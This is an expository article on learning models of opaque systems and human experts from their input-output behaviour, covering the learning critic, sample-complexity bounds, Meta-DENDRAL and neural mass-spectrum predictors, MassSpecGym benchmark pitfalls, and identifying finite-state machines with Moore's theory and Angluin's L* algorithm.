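# Learning to model opaque physical systems and human experts from their observed behaviour

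## Why observed behaviour becomes the standard

Most learning programs improve at a task by comparing their answers with correct ones. In some problems the correct answer is whatever a particular system or person would do, and nobody can look inside the system or get a usable explanation from the person. Researchers have faced this problem when writing programs to model mass spectrometers, sealed machines, aircraft, the atmosphere, physicians, drivers and chess players. In section 3.1 of "The Role of the Critic in Learning Systems" (1981), Thomas Dietterich and Bruce Buchanan, computer scientists at Stanford, explained that when a physical system is opaque, or an expert introspects poorly, the target's overall behaviour is the only information the learner has. The learner can therefore be judged only against that behaviour.

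An *opaque system* is one whose inputs and outputs can be recorded but whose inner workings the learner cannot observe, such as a heating controller welded into a steel box. Its *observed behaviour* is the recorded pairs or sequences of inputs and outputs. For the controller, this is a log of room temperatures and of the times the boiler fired. People can be opaque too. A timber grader may pass or reject boards at a glance, far better than her apprentices can, without being able to explain how. Her inputs are the boards and her outputs are her verdicts, so a program meant to grade as she does can learn only from boards she has marked.

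### The learning model behind the argument

Dietterich and Buchanan elaborated one part of a model that Buchanan, Mitchell, Smith and colleagues proposed in *Models of Learning Systems* (1978). The model was meant as a common vocabulary for learning programs from control engineering, pattern recognition and artificial intelligence. A *performance element* does the task, producing an output for each new input. A *critic* analyses that output against some standard, and a *learning element* turns the critic's findings into specific changes to the performance element's rules or parameters. The model also has an instance selector, which picks the training cases, a shared store called the blackboard, and a "world model" of fixed assumptions. The world model includes the standard itself, so only the program's designer, or a second learning system stacked on top of it, can change what counts as good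 performance.

A *performance standard* is whatever the critic compares with a learner's output to score it. For the timber program, the standard is the grader's verdict on the same board.

The critic can evaluate the output, localise the reasons for a poor one, and recommend a repair. In Donald Waterman's poker program, one of the 1978 examples, the critic decided whether a bet was acceptable, identified the features of the game that mattered for the right bet, and supplied the bet that the program should have made. Buchanan and colleagues treat only evaluation as indispensable. Localising is harder because it requires *credit assignment*, which means working out which part of a model deserves credit or blame for the overall result. If the timber program passes a board that the grader rejected, the fault might lie in how it assesses knots or how it assesses warping, and her verdict alone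 doesn't show which.

One example from control engineering already has the structure of the 1981 argument. An adjustable controller feeds into a machine, and the pair is meant to mimic a third system, the reference model. The critic uses the difference between the pair's output and the reference model's. It needs only the reference model's output, so the model may be a set of equations or an actual piece of equipment.

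### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A learner needs a standard against which to score its output.
2. A record of the target's inner steps would supply a finer standard than the target's final output does.
3. For an opaque system, or an expert who introspects poorly, that record is unavailable.
4. So the target's overall behaviour has to serve as the standard.

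A learning system needs a standard even in unsupervised learning, where the environment supplies no correct answers. Buchanan and colleagues cite the control theorist Yakov Tsypkin's argument that the absence of a teacher is somewhat illusory, because whoever designs the system decides at the outset what counts as good operation. More simply, they define a learning system as one that uses information from one interaction with its environment to improve its performance in later ones, and "improve" already implies a measure. The premise is safe because it is close to a definition, but it leaves open where the standard comes from.

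The claim about inner steps is more substantive. A *global standard* scores the whole output, and a *local standard* scores each step or part that produced it. The grader's verdict on a board is a global standard, while separate marks for knots, splits and damp would be local ones. It seems obvious that the separate marks would help, and in some simple settings we know fairly exactly how much.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study a target that applies one unknown rule T times in a row, adding a symbol each time, and gives the last symbol as its answer. One learner trains on inputs paired with final answers, and another trains on the whole chain of symbols. At test time, both predict only the final answer. If the one-step rule can be learned from examples at all, the number of examples needed by the learner with the chains does not grow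 with T. The proof uses the fact that each chain contains T worked examples of the same rule. For the learner with only the answers, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the family of rules the target belongs to.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, ran a simulation that is closer to the case of a sealed machine. Their target was a finite automaton, a device that reads a string of symbols, moves between internal states, and then accepts or rejects the string. Internal states that affect later outputs but are missing from the record are called *hidden states*. An example is an unrecorded timer that stops a boiler from relighting for three minutes after it shuts off. One learner received the strings and whether each was accepted, and the other also received the sequence of states. Each picked at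 random among the automata that agreed with everything it had received. Over 500 trials, the learner with the states needed between 100 and 1,000 times fewer examples.

The reason is that a wrong automaton can give the right verdict by luck, but will rarely pass through all the right states. To quantify this, Altabaa and colleagues take the negative logarithm of the probability that a wrong candidate matches the target on both the steps and the answer for a random input. The information in the steps, I, is the smallest such value among candidates whose answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. The number of examples needed scales with 1/I, compared with 1/ε for a learner that has only answers. For the automaton, I was roughly 600 times larger than the relevant error level. In a second family of targets, which repeatedly applied a threshold to the last eight bits of a sequence,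 the measured reduction in examples was only about fivefold.

A serious counterargument comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives scores for them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, if the data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from a score for the final outcome is statistically no harder than learning from a score for every step, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. This conflicts with the other results less than it seems to, because the factor is still polynomial if the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of steps. A thousand-step process could therefore need a thousand times as much data without contradicting the guarantee, and that increase would still matter to an engineer who has to collect the data.

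*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which a model trained to predict outcomes must also encode which steps were valid, even though it never receives that information. This requires success to depend tightly on the steps. If the dependence is loose, or if a shortcut in the input reveals the outcome, the model can predict outcomes well while encoding little about the steps.

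So the premise about inner steps holds as a claim about how many examples a learner needs. Seeing the steps reduces that number, sometimes enormously, but a learner without them may still arrive at a good model of the overall behaviour. Altabaa and colleagues show that the reduction can vanish when no model available to the learner generates the data exactly, because the model that best fits the steps may not be the one that best fits the answers.

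Whether a physical system's steps can be observed depends on the instruments available and who holds them. Someone with a cutting torch can open the steel box. An expert can nearly always give some account of what she does, but research on clinicians gives reasons to doubt that such accounts are accurate. An inaccurate account may be worse than none. If the grader reports that she checks knots first but in fact responds to colour, a local standard built on her report would penalise a program for taking the same steps she takes. A local standard is sometimes possible even without a record of the steps. A program with enough background theory can propose steps that would explain the output, as the chemistry program Meta-DENDRAL did for mass spectrometer readings, but those steps are only as reliable as the theory.

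### Fidelity and success at the task

The argument needs repair. Its conclusion follows only if the target's behaviour is the only possible standard, but Dietterich and Buchanan give two other sources for a standard.

One source of correct answers is knowledge that the designer builds in. In one version of Waterman's poker program, an expert player, human or programmed, acted as critic. In the other, the program worked out what the right bet would have been from the opponent's next action and a set of axioms about the game. The other source is deeper search. A game program can compare its quick assessment of a position with the one it reaches after looking many moves further ahead, and treat the deeper one as correct, as Arthur Samuel's checkers program did.

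Neither source involves a target. Search can show that a move wins a piece, but not that a given master would have played it. *Fidelity* is how closely a model reproduces its target's behaviour, and *task success* is how well the model does the job. If the grader passes boards with a certain hairline crack, a faithful copy passes them too, even if they later snap. A load test would reveal the mistake without needing her verdict.

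The 1981 conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form. Observed behaviour is the only standard for judging how faithfully a model reproduces an opaque target, but success at the task can often be judged separately. A weather model's only purpose is to match what the atmosphere does, so fidelity and success are the same. They can differ for a program that copies a physician or a chess player, because it may reproduce the expert's mistakes or do better by departing from the expert's choices.

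In knowledge distillation, engineers train a "student" neural network to copy the outputs of a "teacher" network. This provides some evidence of how far agreement with the teacher and performance on the task can diverge in practice. Although engineers can query the teacher as often as they like, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that students often make very different predictions from their teachers, even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly. In self-distillation, where a network learns from another with the same architecture, the student fails to match the teacher and does better on unseen data. When the teacher was large and much more accurate, such as a group of networks that pool their predictions, closer copying did bring higher accuracy. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only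 a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance on the task. It is therefore a mistake to report agreement with the teacher as task performance, or the reverse.

### Why a finite record never settles the unseen cases

Even if fidelity is the goal and the record is clean, the record covers only some of the possible cases.

If the timber program describes each board by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it is split, damp or warped, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible kinds of board and 2^1,024 possible rules for passing or rejecting them. Suppose the grader marks 140 boards, all of different kinds. Her marks place no constraint on the other 884 kinds, so 2^884 rules fit the record perfectly. For any kind she hasn't marked, exactly half of those rules pass it and half reject it. Dietterich argues more generally in *Machine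 Learning*, a later review of the field, that the value of an unknown function at one point implies nothing about its value anywhere else, and that people get round this by making assumptions.

Those assumptions are the learner's *inductive bias*. They lead it to select one of the many models that fit its data. The timber program, for example, is limited to rules in the form of a checklist. Dietterich distinguishes this kind of bias, which restricts the set of candidate rules, from a bias that keeps all the candidates and ranks them, such as by trying short rules before long ones.

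Restricting the candidate rules makes it possible to say how many examples are enough. H is the set of candidate rules, and |H| is the number of rules in it. For each feature, a checklist, or conjunction, can require the board to have it, require the board to lack it, or leave it out. With ten features, |H| = 3^10 = 59,049.

Now call a rule bad if it disagrees with the grader on more than a fraction ε of the boards that come through the mill. The probability that a bad rule agrees with her on one randomly drawn board is at most 1 − ε. For m independent draws it is at most (1 − ε)^m. There are no more than |H| bad rules, so the probability that even one of them agrees with her on all m boards is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is never more than |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no greater than δ, and solving for m, gives

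m ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ln|H|).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00 and ln|H| is about 10.99. Ten times their sum is 139.8, so 140 boards suffice. *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of course notes from Montana State University, gives the same figure. With probability at least 95% over the draw of the boards, *every* checklist that agrees with the grader on all 140 will disagree with her on at most a tenth of future boards. The number of examples required grows slowly. For thirty features, 5% error and 99% confidence, *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a textbook section, gives about 752.

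Without the restriction to checklists, ln|H| rises to about 710 and the same formula gives 7,128 boards, seven times the number of kinds that exist. After that many boards, the program has been shown nearly every kind that turns up with any frequency, so there is little left to predict. 140 boards are enough because of the bias, the restriction to checklists. Many models have adjustable real-valued parameters, which make |H| infinite, so the formula fails as it stands. Theorists then use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of cases that the candidate rules can label in every possible way, to derive similar bounds.

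### What the bound takes for granted

Tom Mitchell's lecture slides, also titled *Computational Learning Theory*, give three conditions for the guarantee. The training cases must be independent random draws, the labels must contain no errors, and the target's own rule must be among the candidates. A real grader sometimes makes mistakes, and she may well use a rule that no checklist can express. If her rule may lie outside H, the slides give m ≥ (1/2ε²)(ln(1/δ) + ln|H|), or 700 boards for the same figures. Even with this larger sample, the guarantee is weaker. It says only that the chosen checklist's error on future boards will exceed its error on the record by no more than ε, so if every checklist fits poorly, the chosen one will too.

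The most important condition for copying opaque systems is that test cases come from the same source as training cases. Suppose the grader's real rule is "no split and not damp", but she marks boards at a mill with a drying kiln, where no board is ever damp. The program learns the rule "no split". It will agree with her on every board at that mill, so the bound holds. If the company then installs the program at a second mill, where half the unsplit boards are damp, it will wrongly pass those damp boards. Training on more boards from the first mill would not prevent this, because none of them would be damp. The errors come from *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which people use it.

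Two more terms describe what went wrong. Two systems have *behavioural equivalence* if no allowed input makes their outputs differ. "No split" and "no split and not damp" are equivalent only as long as damp boards are not allowed. *Identifiability* is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. We can never identify the grader's attitude to damp from the first mill's boards, but we could from a handful of damp ones. Some questions stay open whatever boards she marks, such as whether she checks for splits or damp first, because her verdicts would be the same either way.

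Independent draws also poorly describe targets that change over time. *System identification*, the engineering discipline of modelling dynamic systems from measured inputs and outputs, therefore usually works with sequences. An engineer might vary a boiler's fuel valve for an hour and fit equations to the temperatures that follow. When the target is a person at the controls, the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of actions, for each situation, such as "brake when the gap falls below two car lengths". *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to output the action a demonstrator took in the same recorded situation, for instance by pairing frames from a dashboard camera with a driver's steering angles. Once the cloned policy is steering, each action affects the next frame, so a small error can carry the car into situations that the driver never recorded.

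## A mass spectrometer and the molecules fed into it

Chemists use a mass spectrometer to help work out a molecule's structure, meaning which atoms bond to which. The instrument breaks up the molecules in a sample and produces a chart of peaks called a *mass spectrum*. Because nobody observes the bonds breaking, a program that models the instrument has only molecules and their mass spectra to learn from, which is the situation described in the 1981 argument.

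Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) explain in *DENDRAL* how the classic instrument works. A beam of electrons breaks the molecules into fragments, many of them electrically charged. An electric field accelerates the charged fragments, and a magnetic field bends the paths of lighter ones more sharply, which sorts them by the ratio of mass to charge. Most of these fragments have a single charge, so a peak's position gives the mass of a fragment, and its height shows how many fragments of that mass arrived. Molecules of the same compound do not all break in the same places. Single bonds generally break more easily than double bonds, for example, so some peaks are much taller than others.

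### From peaks to rules

DENDRAL was a Stanford project, begun in 1965, whose programs inferred molecular structures from mass spectra. The programs needed rules about which bonds break in which surroundings, and at first chemists had to supply them in long sessions with programmers. A later program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned the rules from measured spectra of known molecules. Each rule gives a pattern of atoms and bonds, the bonds that break wherever that pattern occurs, and any hydrogen atoms that move from one fragment to the other.

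The program needs a starting theory of what could happen inside the instrument. The loosest, which the project called the *zero-order theory*, is that every bond breaks, alone and in every combination. This predicts far too many peaks. The *half-order theory* lets nearly every bond break but rules out the least plausible cases. In the version that Lindsay and colleagues describe, double, triple and aromatic bonds stay intact, no more than three bonds break in total, two bonds to the same carbon atom cannot both break (bonds to hydrogen aside), and at most two hydrogen atoms move between fragments. A chemist could tighten or loosen these limits for each run.

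The half-order theory gives a list of possible fragments for a known molecule. Their masses make up a simulated spectrum, which a routine called INTSUM (short for "interpretation and summary") compares with the measured one. For each important measured peak, INTSUM searches the list for every breakage that would leave a charged fragment of the right composition, and records those breakages as possible explanations. It then compiles a table of which molecules show evidence of each breakage and how strong the peaks are.

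In one run, the chemists gave the program 13 spectra from steroids that share a 19-carbon skeleton. The half-order theory allowed 36 ways of breaking the skeleton. For one molecule, about a third of the total signal remained unexplained, and the chemists could then loosen the theory or add a specific process to it.

INTSUM's table refers to numbered bonds in one skeleton, so it doesn't contain general rules. A second routine, RULEGEN, starts from the rule that any bond breaks and narrows it one feature at a time, for instance by requiring a certain type of atom next to the bond. It keeps a narrower rule only if that rule predicts fewer fragments per molecule and still applies to at least half of the molecules. Normally the narrower rule must also apply to as many molecules as the rule it came from.

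RULEGEN uses only the peaks that are present. A third routine, RULEMOD, also counts the predictions that fail, and gives each rule the score

I × (P + U − 2N).

P is the number of times the rule applied and there was a matching peak, U is the number of times it explained a peak that no other rule could, N is the number of times it applied and there was no matching peak, and I is the average intensity of the peaks that support it. A missing peak lowers a rule's score by twice as much as a matching peak raises it. After choosing the best rule, RULEMOD removes the peaks that the rule explained and scores the remaining rules again, so that the same evidence doesn't count towards two rules. It typically reduced a set of 25 to 100 rules to between 8 and 12 that covered substantially the same data with fewer wrong predictions.

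### An invented molecule

Suppose a molecule is a chain of four blocks, A–B–C–D, with masses of 15, 30, 25 and 40 units. For simplicity, only one bond breaks at a time and the charge always stays on the left-hand piece. The simulated spectrum then has three peaks.

| Bond that breaks | Charged fragment | Predicted peak | In the measured spectrum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | A | 15 | No |
| B–C | A–B | 45 | Yes |
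| C–D | A–B–C | 70 | Yes |

A global standard would show only that the simulated spectrum as a whole is wrong. But the peaks at 45 and 70 each have exactly one possible source, so we can credit the rules for B–C and C–D and blame the rule for A–B.

One failure isn't enough to throw that rule out. Say it had succeeded on three other molecules, each time as the only explanation of a peak, and those peaks had an average intensity of 4. Its score was 4 × (3 + 3) = 24, and the new failure lowers it to 4 × (3 + 3 − 2) = 16. If block B contained a double bond in all three successes and has none here, RULEMOD can add the double bond to the rule's left side. The rule then no longer applies to this molecule, so the failed prediction disappears and the score returns to 24. In the terms of *Models of Learning Systems*, the critic has diagnosed the rule as too general and recommended adding a feature.

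This works because parts of the output correspond to parts of the model. The half-order theory supplies the correspondence, so the measured spectrum, a global standard, can provide a local standard for each rule even though no one observes a bond break. Mistakes in the theory carry over to the local standards. If a double bond did break in the instrument, the theory would leave the resulting peak unexplained or attribute it to another breakage that gives the same fragment.

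INTSUM's explanations can also be only as specific as the peaks allow. The steroid skeleton has two methyl groups, each made of one carbon atom and three hydrogens, with a mass of 15 units. All 13 spectra had a peak for a molecule that had lost 15 units, and in all 13 INTSUM listed both methyl groups as possible sources. More spectra of the same kind would not have shown which group was lost. A chemist could find out by changing the input molecule. Replacing the three hydrogens of one methyl group with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, would mean that losing that group removed 18 units instead of 15.

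When an output cannot be divided among separate causes, Dietterich and Buchanan advise learning larger units. For example, instead of a separate rule for each methyl group, a program could learn one rule for the loss of either, which can be tested against the peak. At the extreme, if an instrument recorded only the total number of charged fragments, a program could not match that total to single bonds and could learn only how whole molecules affect it. Learning larger units makes the results less general, because a fact about a whole molecule may apply to very few others, whereas a rule about one bond and its neighbours applies to any molecule containing that arrangement.

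### Neural networks that predict spectra

The leading spectrum predictors are now neural networks trained on large collections of measured spectra. Researchers usually build them because chemists identify an unknown substance by comparing its spectrum with a library, which fails if the library lacks the molecule. *Rapid Prediction of Electron-Ionization Mass Spectrometry using Neural Networks* (Wei, Belanger and colleagues, 2018) proposed filling the gaps with predicted spectra. Its network took about 5 milliseconds per molecule, and the right molecule was among the ten best matches 91.8% of the time.

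More recent work mostly concerns *tandem* mass spectrometry, in which the instrument selects ions of one mass and then breaks them up, often by colliding them with a gas. Some of these models are still designed to explain a spectrum through the processes that produce it. For example, Young, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the network in *FraGNNet* a structured internal representation for this purpose.

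The main public test, MassSpecGym, contains 231,104 spectra of 28,929 molecules, according to *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026). The training set has 194,119 spectra of 22,746 molecules, the test set has 17,556 spectra of 2,998 molecules, and the rest are for validation. The designers required a distance of at least 10 between any training molecule and any test molecule, where the distance is the number of bonds left over after matching the largest structure the two share. The headline results therefore already measure performance on molecules unlike those in training.

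In the retrieval test, a program receives a measured spectrum and a list of up to 256 candidate molecules, and has to rank the right one first. A spectrum predictor ranks the candidates by simulating a spectrum for each and comparing it with the measured one. DENDRAL ranked candidates similarly, by how much of the measured spectrum the half-order theory could produce from each. In one version of the test, the program also receives the chemical formula, and every candidate contains the same atoms in a different arrangement.

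*MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) evaluated two leading predictors, ICEBERG and GLACIER, on this version. *MS-AGG* (Wang, Chen and Hassoun, 2026) trained a program to combine ICEBERG's scores with those of two other systems and with clues from similar molecules in a spectral library.

| Ranking method, formula known | Right molecule first | Right molecule in top 20 | Source |
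|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 3.06% | 27.74% | Liu and colleagues |
| ICEBERG | 36.18% | 78.83% | Liu and colleagues |
| GLACIER | 39.47% | 80.46% | Liu and colleagues |
| Learned combination | 46.98% | 88.21% | Wang and colleagues |
| Database order, spectrum ignored | 49.98% | 61.04% | Liu and colleagues |

The last row gives reason to doubt that retrieval accuracy measures fidelity. Liu and colleagues simply kept the candidates in the order PubChem, a public chemical database, returned them, and the right molecule came first about half the time. Molecules with measured spectra tend to be common or easy to make, while the wrong candidates are often obscure. Another program reached 99.66% by using a formatting difference between the right answer's chemical notation and the rest. Once every candidate had the same formatting, its accuracy fell to 8.20%. Liu and colleagues found evaluation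 problems in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported MassSpecGym results during the benchmark's first year.

ICEBERG and GLACIER rank candidates by comparing spectra, so the order of a database listing cannot help them directly. They might still gain an advantage if they simulate familiar kinds of molecules more accurately than obscure ones. Wang and colleagues replaced the database candidates with decoys, mostly generated by a language model trained on molecules with measured spectra, and ICEBERG still ranked the right molecule first 42.68% of the time. A predictor that relied mainly on the obscurity of the wrong answers would probably have done much worse.

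Xue, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Auditing two-stage MS/MS molecular retrieval on MassSpecGym v1.5*, ran more direct checks on a different kind of system, one that compares numerical encodings of spectra and molecules instead of simulating spectra. Without the formula, the system ranked the right molecule first for 31.05% of test spectra. They then swapped in the spectrum of a different molecule with the same mass and ion type. Accuracy dropped by 9.0 percentage points, or by 15.3 when every molecule counted equally regardless of how many spectra it had. It should have collapsed if the system had depended wholly on the peaks, so some of the accuracy evidently comes from the mass and the list of candidates.

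The second stage of this system uses a method very close to the half-order theory. It cuts each leading candidate at a single bond outside a ring or at two bonds within a ring, allows for up to two hydrogen atoms gained or lost, and checks which measured peaks the pieces could account for. Detailed features based on these matches raised accuracy by 2.52 points over a ranker that had only summary scores. A learned measure of how well each peak fits each fragment did no better than treating all the possible matches alike. So dividing the output into peaks still helps, some fifty years after INTSUM, even though a fragment with the right mass is still only a possible explanation for a peak.

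Xue and colleagues also measured how much the system relies on having trained on similar molecules. They picked 200 validation molecules that were well covered by the training set, removed their close neighbours from it, and retrained the first stage. The right molecule was then in the top 20 for 62.0% of spectra, compared with 91.0% when they removed the same amount of training data at random. The benchmark already keeps training and validation molecules apart, so accuracy on unfamiliar chemistry may be well below the main reported figures.

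A good simulator can make up for some of the missing measurements. MIST, a program that predicts structural features from a spectrum, ranked the right molecule first 9.57% of the time when trained only on measured spectra. After Liu and colleagues added GLACIER's simulated spectra of four million other molecules, it reached 40.31%. However, those molecules only had to be at a distance greater than 2 from every test molecule, rather than the benchmark's usual 10, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well MIST handles unfamiliar molecules.

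### What a spectrum leaves open

Even a perfect simulator of the instrument would not always rank the right molecule first. Wang and colleagues note that different molecules can give very similar spectra. A perfect simulator would reproduce that similarity, so those molecules would still not be identifiable from their spectra.

Stereoisomers have the same atoms and bonds but differ in how the atoms sit in space, as mirror images do. Lindsay and colleagues describe mass spectrometry as largely insensitive to such differences. The early DENDRAL programs treated stereoisomers as one molecule, and Liu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks do the same. FRIGID, a program that proposes structures from scratch instead of choosing from a list, gets 9.05% of its first guesses right if only the bonds have to match, and 4.97% if the arrangement in space has to match too.

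It is hard to know how many of the remaining retrieval errors come from ambiguous spectra. In Wang and colleagues' test with known formulas, for 31.4% of spectra, neither their combined program nor any of the 19 measures it drew on ranked the right molecule first. Some of those spectra may fit two candidates equally well, while others may need a better model. Measuring both candidates on the same instrument would distinguish these cases, but most wrong candidates have no measured spectrum.

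The instrument's settings cause a different problem. The same molecule breaks up differently depending on the collision energy, which is how hard the ions hit the gas. *MassFormer* (2021) tested a spectrum predictor by checking how its output changed with this energy. Yet roughly half of MassSpecGym's test spectra have no recorded collision energy. Suppose a peak has a height of 80 at low energy and 20 at high energy, and the training data contain equal numbers of each with no energy labels. A network that minimises squared error will predict 50, which the instrument produces at neither setting.

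To run ICEBERG on the incomplete records, Liu and colleagues estimated the missing collision energies, while Wang and colleagues assumed 30 electronvolts throughout. Both found that ICEBERG ranked the right molecule first about 36% of the time, but since neither had the true values, this doesn't show that those values would make no difference. Unlike a hidden state, the collision energy is something the operator chose and could have recorded. Varying the energy could also help tell similar molecules apart, because two that give nearly the same spectrum at one energy may give different spectra at another. Wang and colleagues suggest adding spectra taken under different fragmentation conditions and separate measurements, such as how long a molecule takes to pass through a chromatography column.

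## A sealed machine with hidden states

A mass spectrum depends on the current sample and hardly at all on earlier ones. Many other machines have a memory, so the same input can give different outputs at different times. The simplest of them is a sealed box with a few buttons, a lamp and a limited number of hidden states. It is simple enough that mathematicians have proved what someone can and cannot learn about it by pressing the buttons.

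### Three states and a lamp

A *finite-state machine* is always in one of a finite number of states, and each input moves it to a next state that depends only on the current state and the input. Suppose a box has a green button, a red button and a lamp, and works like this:

| State | Lamp | Green button leads to | Red button leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Off | Primed | Idle |
| Primed | Off | Lit | Idle |
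| Lit | On | Lit | Idle |

Two green presses in a row turn the lamp on, and a red press turns it off. The box starts in the Idle state, and a reset switch returns it there. An experimenter sees only the buttons and the lamp.

The lamp is off in both Idle and Primed, but pressing the green button turns it on from Primed and leaves it off from Idle. So an experimenter who finds the lamp off can't predict what the green button will do without knowing the earlier presses.

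### What experiments can prove

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out the theory in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). His experimenter can try any inputs and watch the outputs, but can't open the machine.

Some internal differences never show on the outside. Suppose a second manufacturer builds the box with two lit states, Lit-1 and Lit-2. A green press in Primed leads to Lit-1, further green presses alternate between Lit-1 and Lit-2, and a red press in either leads to Idle. To prove that the two boxes are behaviourally equivalent, we can pair Idle with Idle, Primed with Primed, and Lit with both Lit-1 and Lit-2. Paired states have the same lamp, and pressing the same button in both leads to another pair. Boxes that both start in Idle therefore stay paired after any sequence of presses, and their lamps always agree. Moore showed that such machines share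 one smallest equivalent, unique apart from the names of its states, which is the most an experimenter can hope to find.

When two states do differ, a short experiment can show it. If any sequence of inputs distinguishes two states of an n-state machine, then some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs does. To see why, sort the states into groups by their lamps. Then split any group in which the same button leads some members to one group and some to another, and repeat. Each round of splitting adds at least one group, there can never be more than n groups, and once a round splits nothing, no later round will. In the three-state box, the lamp separates Lit from the other two states, and one round with the green button separates Idle from Primed. (The experimenter can read this lamp before pressing anything, so n − 2 presses are in fact enough.)

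Without a reset switch or a second copy of the machine, pressing a button can also destroy the evidence of where the machine started. A red press does this to our box by sending it to Idle from every state. Moore constructed a machine in which every pair of states can be told apart by some experiment, yet no single experiment can reveal which state the machine began in. He compared this to the uncertainty principle in physics.

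An experimenter can identify the box completely, up to equivalence, if it has a reset switch and a known upper limit on its number of states. Two candidate boxes, each with up to three states, can be treated as one machine with up to six. If the boxes aren't equivalent, some sequence of at most four presses will make their lamps differ. Two buttons allow 2^4 = 16 sequences of four presses, so the experimenter can identify the box by running all 16 from reset and noting the lamp after every press. The number of sequences grows quickly with the limit on states. For a limit of ten, there are 262,144 sequences, each 18 presses long.

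Without a limit on the number of states, no finite experiment is enough to identify the box. If the longest sequence anyone has tried is 1,000 presses, a box with a hidden counter could match the three-state box for all 1,000 and then keep its lamp off forever. A longer experiment would rule out that box but not one with a larger counter. Software testers face the same problem. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) points out that for any finite set of tests, one can construct a machine that passes all of them and still differs from the intended one.

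The limit therefore has to come from outside the record. Under Lotfi Zadeh's 1956 definition of system identification, which Gaines quotes in *General System Identification*, the experimenter starts with a class of models known to contain one for the box. Gaines warns that the class of all finite-state machines is far too broad, because it contains an exact fit for any finite record. He found that a deterministic machine fitted to a random sequence, such as coin tosses, needs on average almost as many states as the sequence has symbols, so it is little more than a copy of the record. A preference for machines with few states is an inductive bias, and the record cannot justify it.

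### A lock and a dud

The difference between two boxes can be hard to find even when a few button presses would reveal it. For example, one box might be a lock with ten digit buttons, a six-digit code and a lamp that comes on when the lock opens. After a wrong digit, nothing works until someone resets the lock. It has eight states: one for each number of correct digits so far, from zero to five, plus open and jammed. The other box might be a dud, with the same buttons but a lamp that never comes on.

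Each try rules out one of the 10^6 = 1,000,000 codes. In the worst case, the lock and the dud behave identically until the millionth try, and reaching it takes nearly 116 days at ten seconds a try. Moore's theorem guarantees that a short sequence separates the starting state from the jammed one, and here six presses are enough. But finding those presses by his grouping method requires the table of states, which the experimenter doesn't have.

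If the test consists of random codes, the dud is also an excellent model of the lock, because the two agree 99.9999% of the time. It would satisfy a bound on average error, like the one for the timber grader's checklist, but it wouldn't help anyone who needs to open the lock.

### Learning the box with L*

The computer scientist Dana Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, introduced an algorithm called L* that usually needs far fewer experiments than trying every sequence. Like an engineer moving an aircraft's controls to see how it responds, the learner chooses its own inputs. It can ask two kinds of question:

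- A *membership question* gives a sequence of presses, and the answer is whether the lamp is on after that sequence from reset.
- An *equivalence question* gives a complete guess at the machine. As Angluin defines it, the answer is either yes or a *counterexample*, a sequence on which the guess and the box disagree.

To learn the three-state box, the program starts with the empty sequence as its only candidate state. It asks whether the lamp is on after no presses, after green (G) and after red (R). The lamp is off each time, so the simplest machine that fits has one state and a lamp that never comes on. The program submits this machine as an equivalence question and receives the counterexample GG.

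It now adds GG and its prefix G to the candidate states. It also tests each sequence made by adding one press to a candidate. The lamp is on after GG and GGG, and off after GR and GGR.

These answers reveal a problem. With only the current lamp to go by, "no presses" and G look like the same state. Yet one more green press leaves the lamp off after the first and turns it on after the second. In Smofsky and Panangaden's write-up of the algorithm, *Learning Automata* (2024), a table with this fault is not *consistent*. The repair is to add a column for the press that exposed the difference. Filling it in takes four new questions, about RG, GRG, GGGG and GGRG, and gives the finished *observation table*:

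| Presses from reset | Lamp now | Lamp after one more green |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | Off |
| G | Off | On |
| GG | On | On |
| R | Off | Off |
| GR | Off | Off |
| GGG | On | On |
| GGR | Off | Off |

The top three rows are all different, so the guess now has three states, which correspond to Idle, Primed and Lit. The other rows give the remaining transitions. For example, the row for GR matches the row for no presses, so a red press in Primed leads to Idle. If one of the other rows had matched none of the top three, the table would not have been *closed*, and the program would have made that row a new state.

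The answer to the second equivalence question is yes. By then the program has asked two equivalence questions and 11 membership questions. Because the lamp is visible throughout, four runs from reset, with 13 presses in total, are enough to answer all the membership questions. The exhaustive method took 16 runs and 64 presses.

Each guess is the smallest machine that fits the table, so the preference for few states is built into L*. Each counterexample forces at least one new state, so L* makes at most n − 1 wrong guesses about a box whose smallest equivalent machine has n states. The number of membership questions grows polynomially with n, the number of buttons and the length of the counterexamples, whereas the number of sequences in the exhaustive method grows exponentially with n.

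### Replacing the oracle with tests

The equivalence question assumes an *oracle* that always gives the correct answer about whether the guess is right and can supply a counterexample if it is wrong. Much of the algorithm's efficiency depends on this oracle. When L* is learning the combination lock, its first guess is again the dud, and every possible counterexample begins with the six-digit code. An experimenter without the oracle could need a million tries to find that code. Once L* has the code, it needs one more easily found counterexample and fewer than a thousand membership questions to learn the rest.

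Nobody has such an oracle for a real sealed device, but the survey *Model Learning* reports that the most efficient algorithms in use all still follow Angluin's approach. Engineers replace the oracle with *conformance testing*. They generate a set of input sequences from the current guess and run them on the device. Any sequence whose outputs differ from the guess's predictions is a counterexample, and if there are none, they accept the guess.

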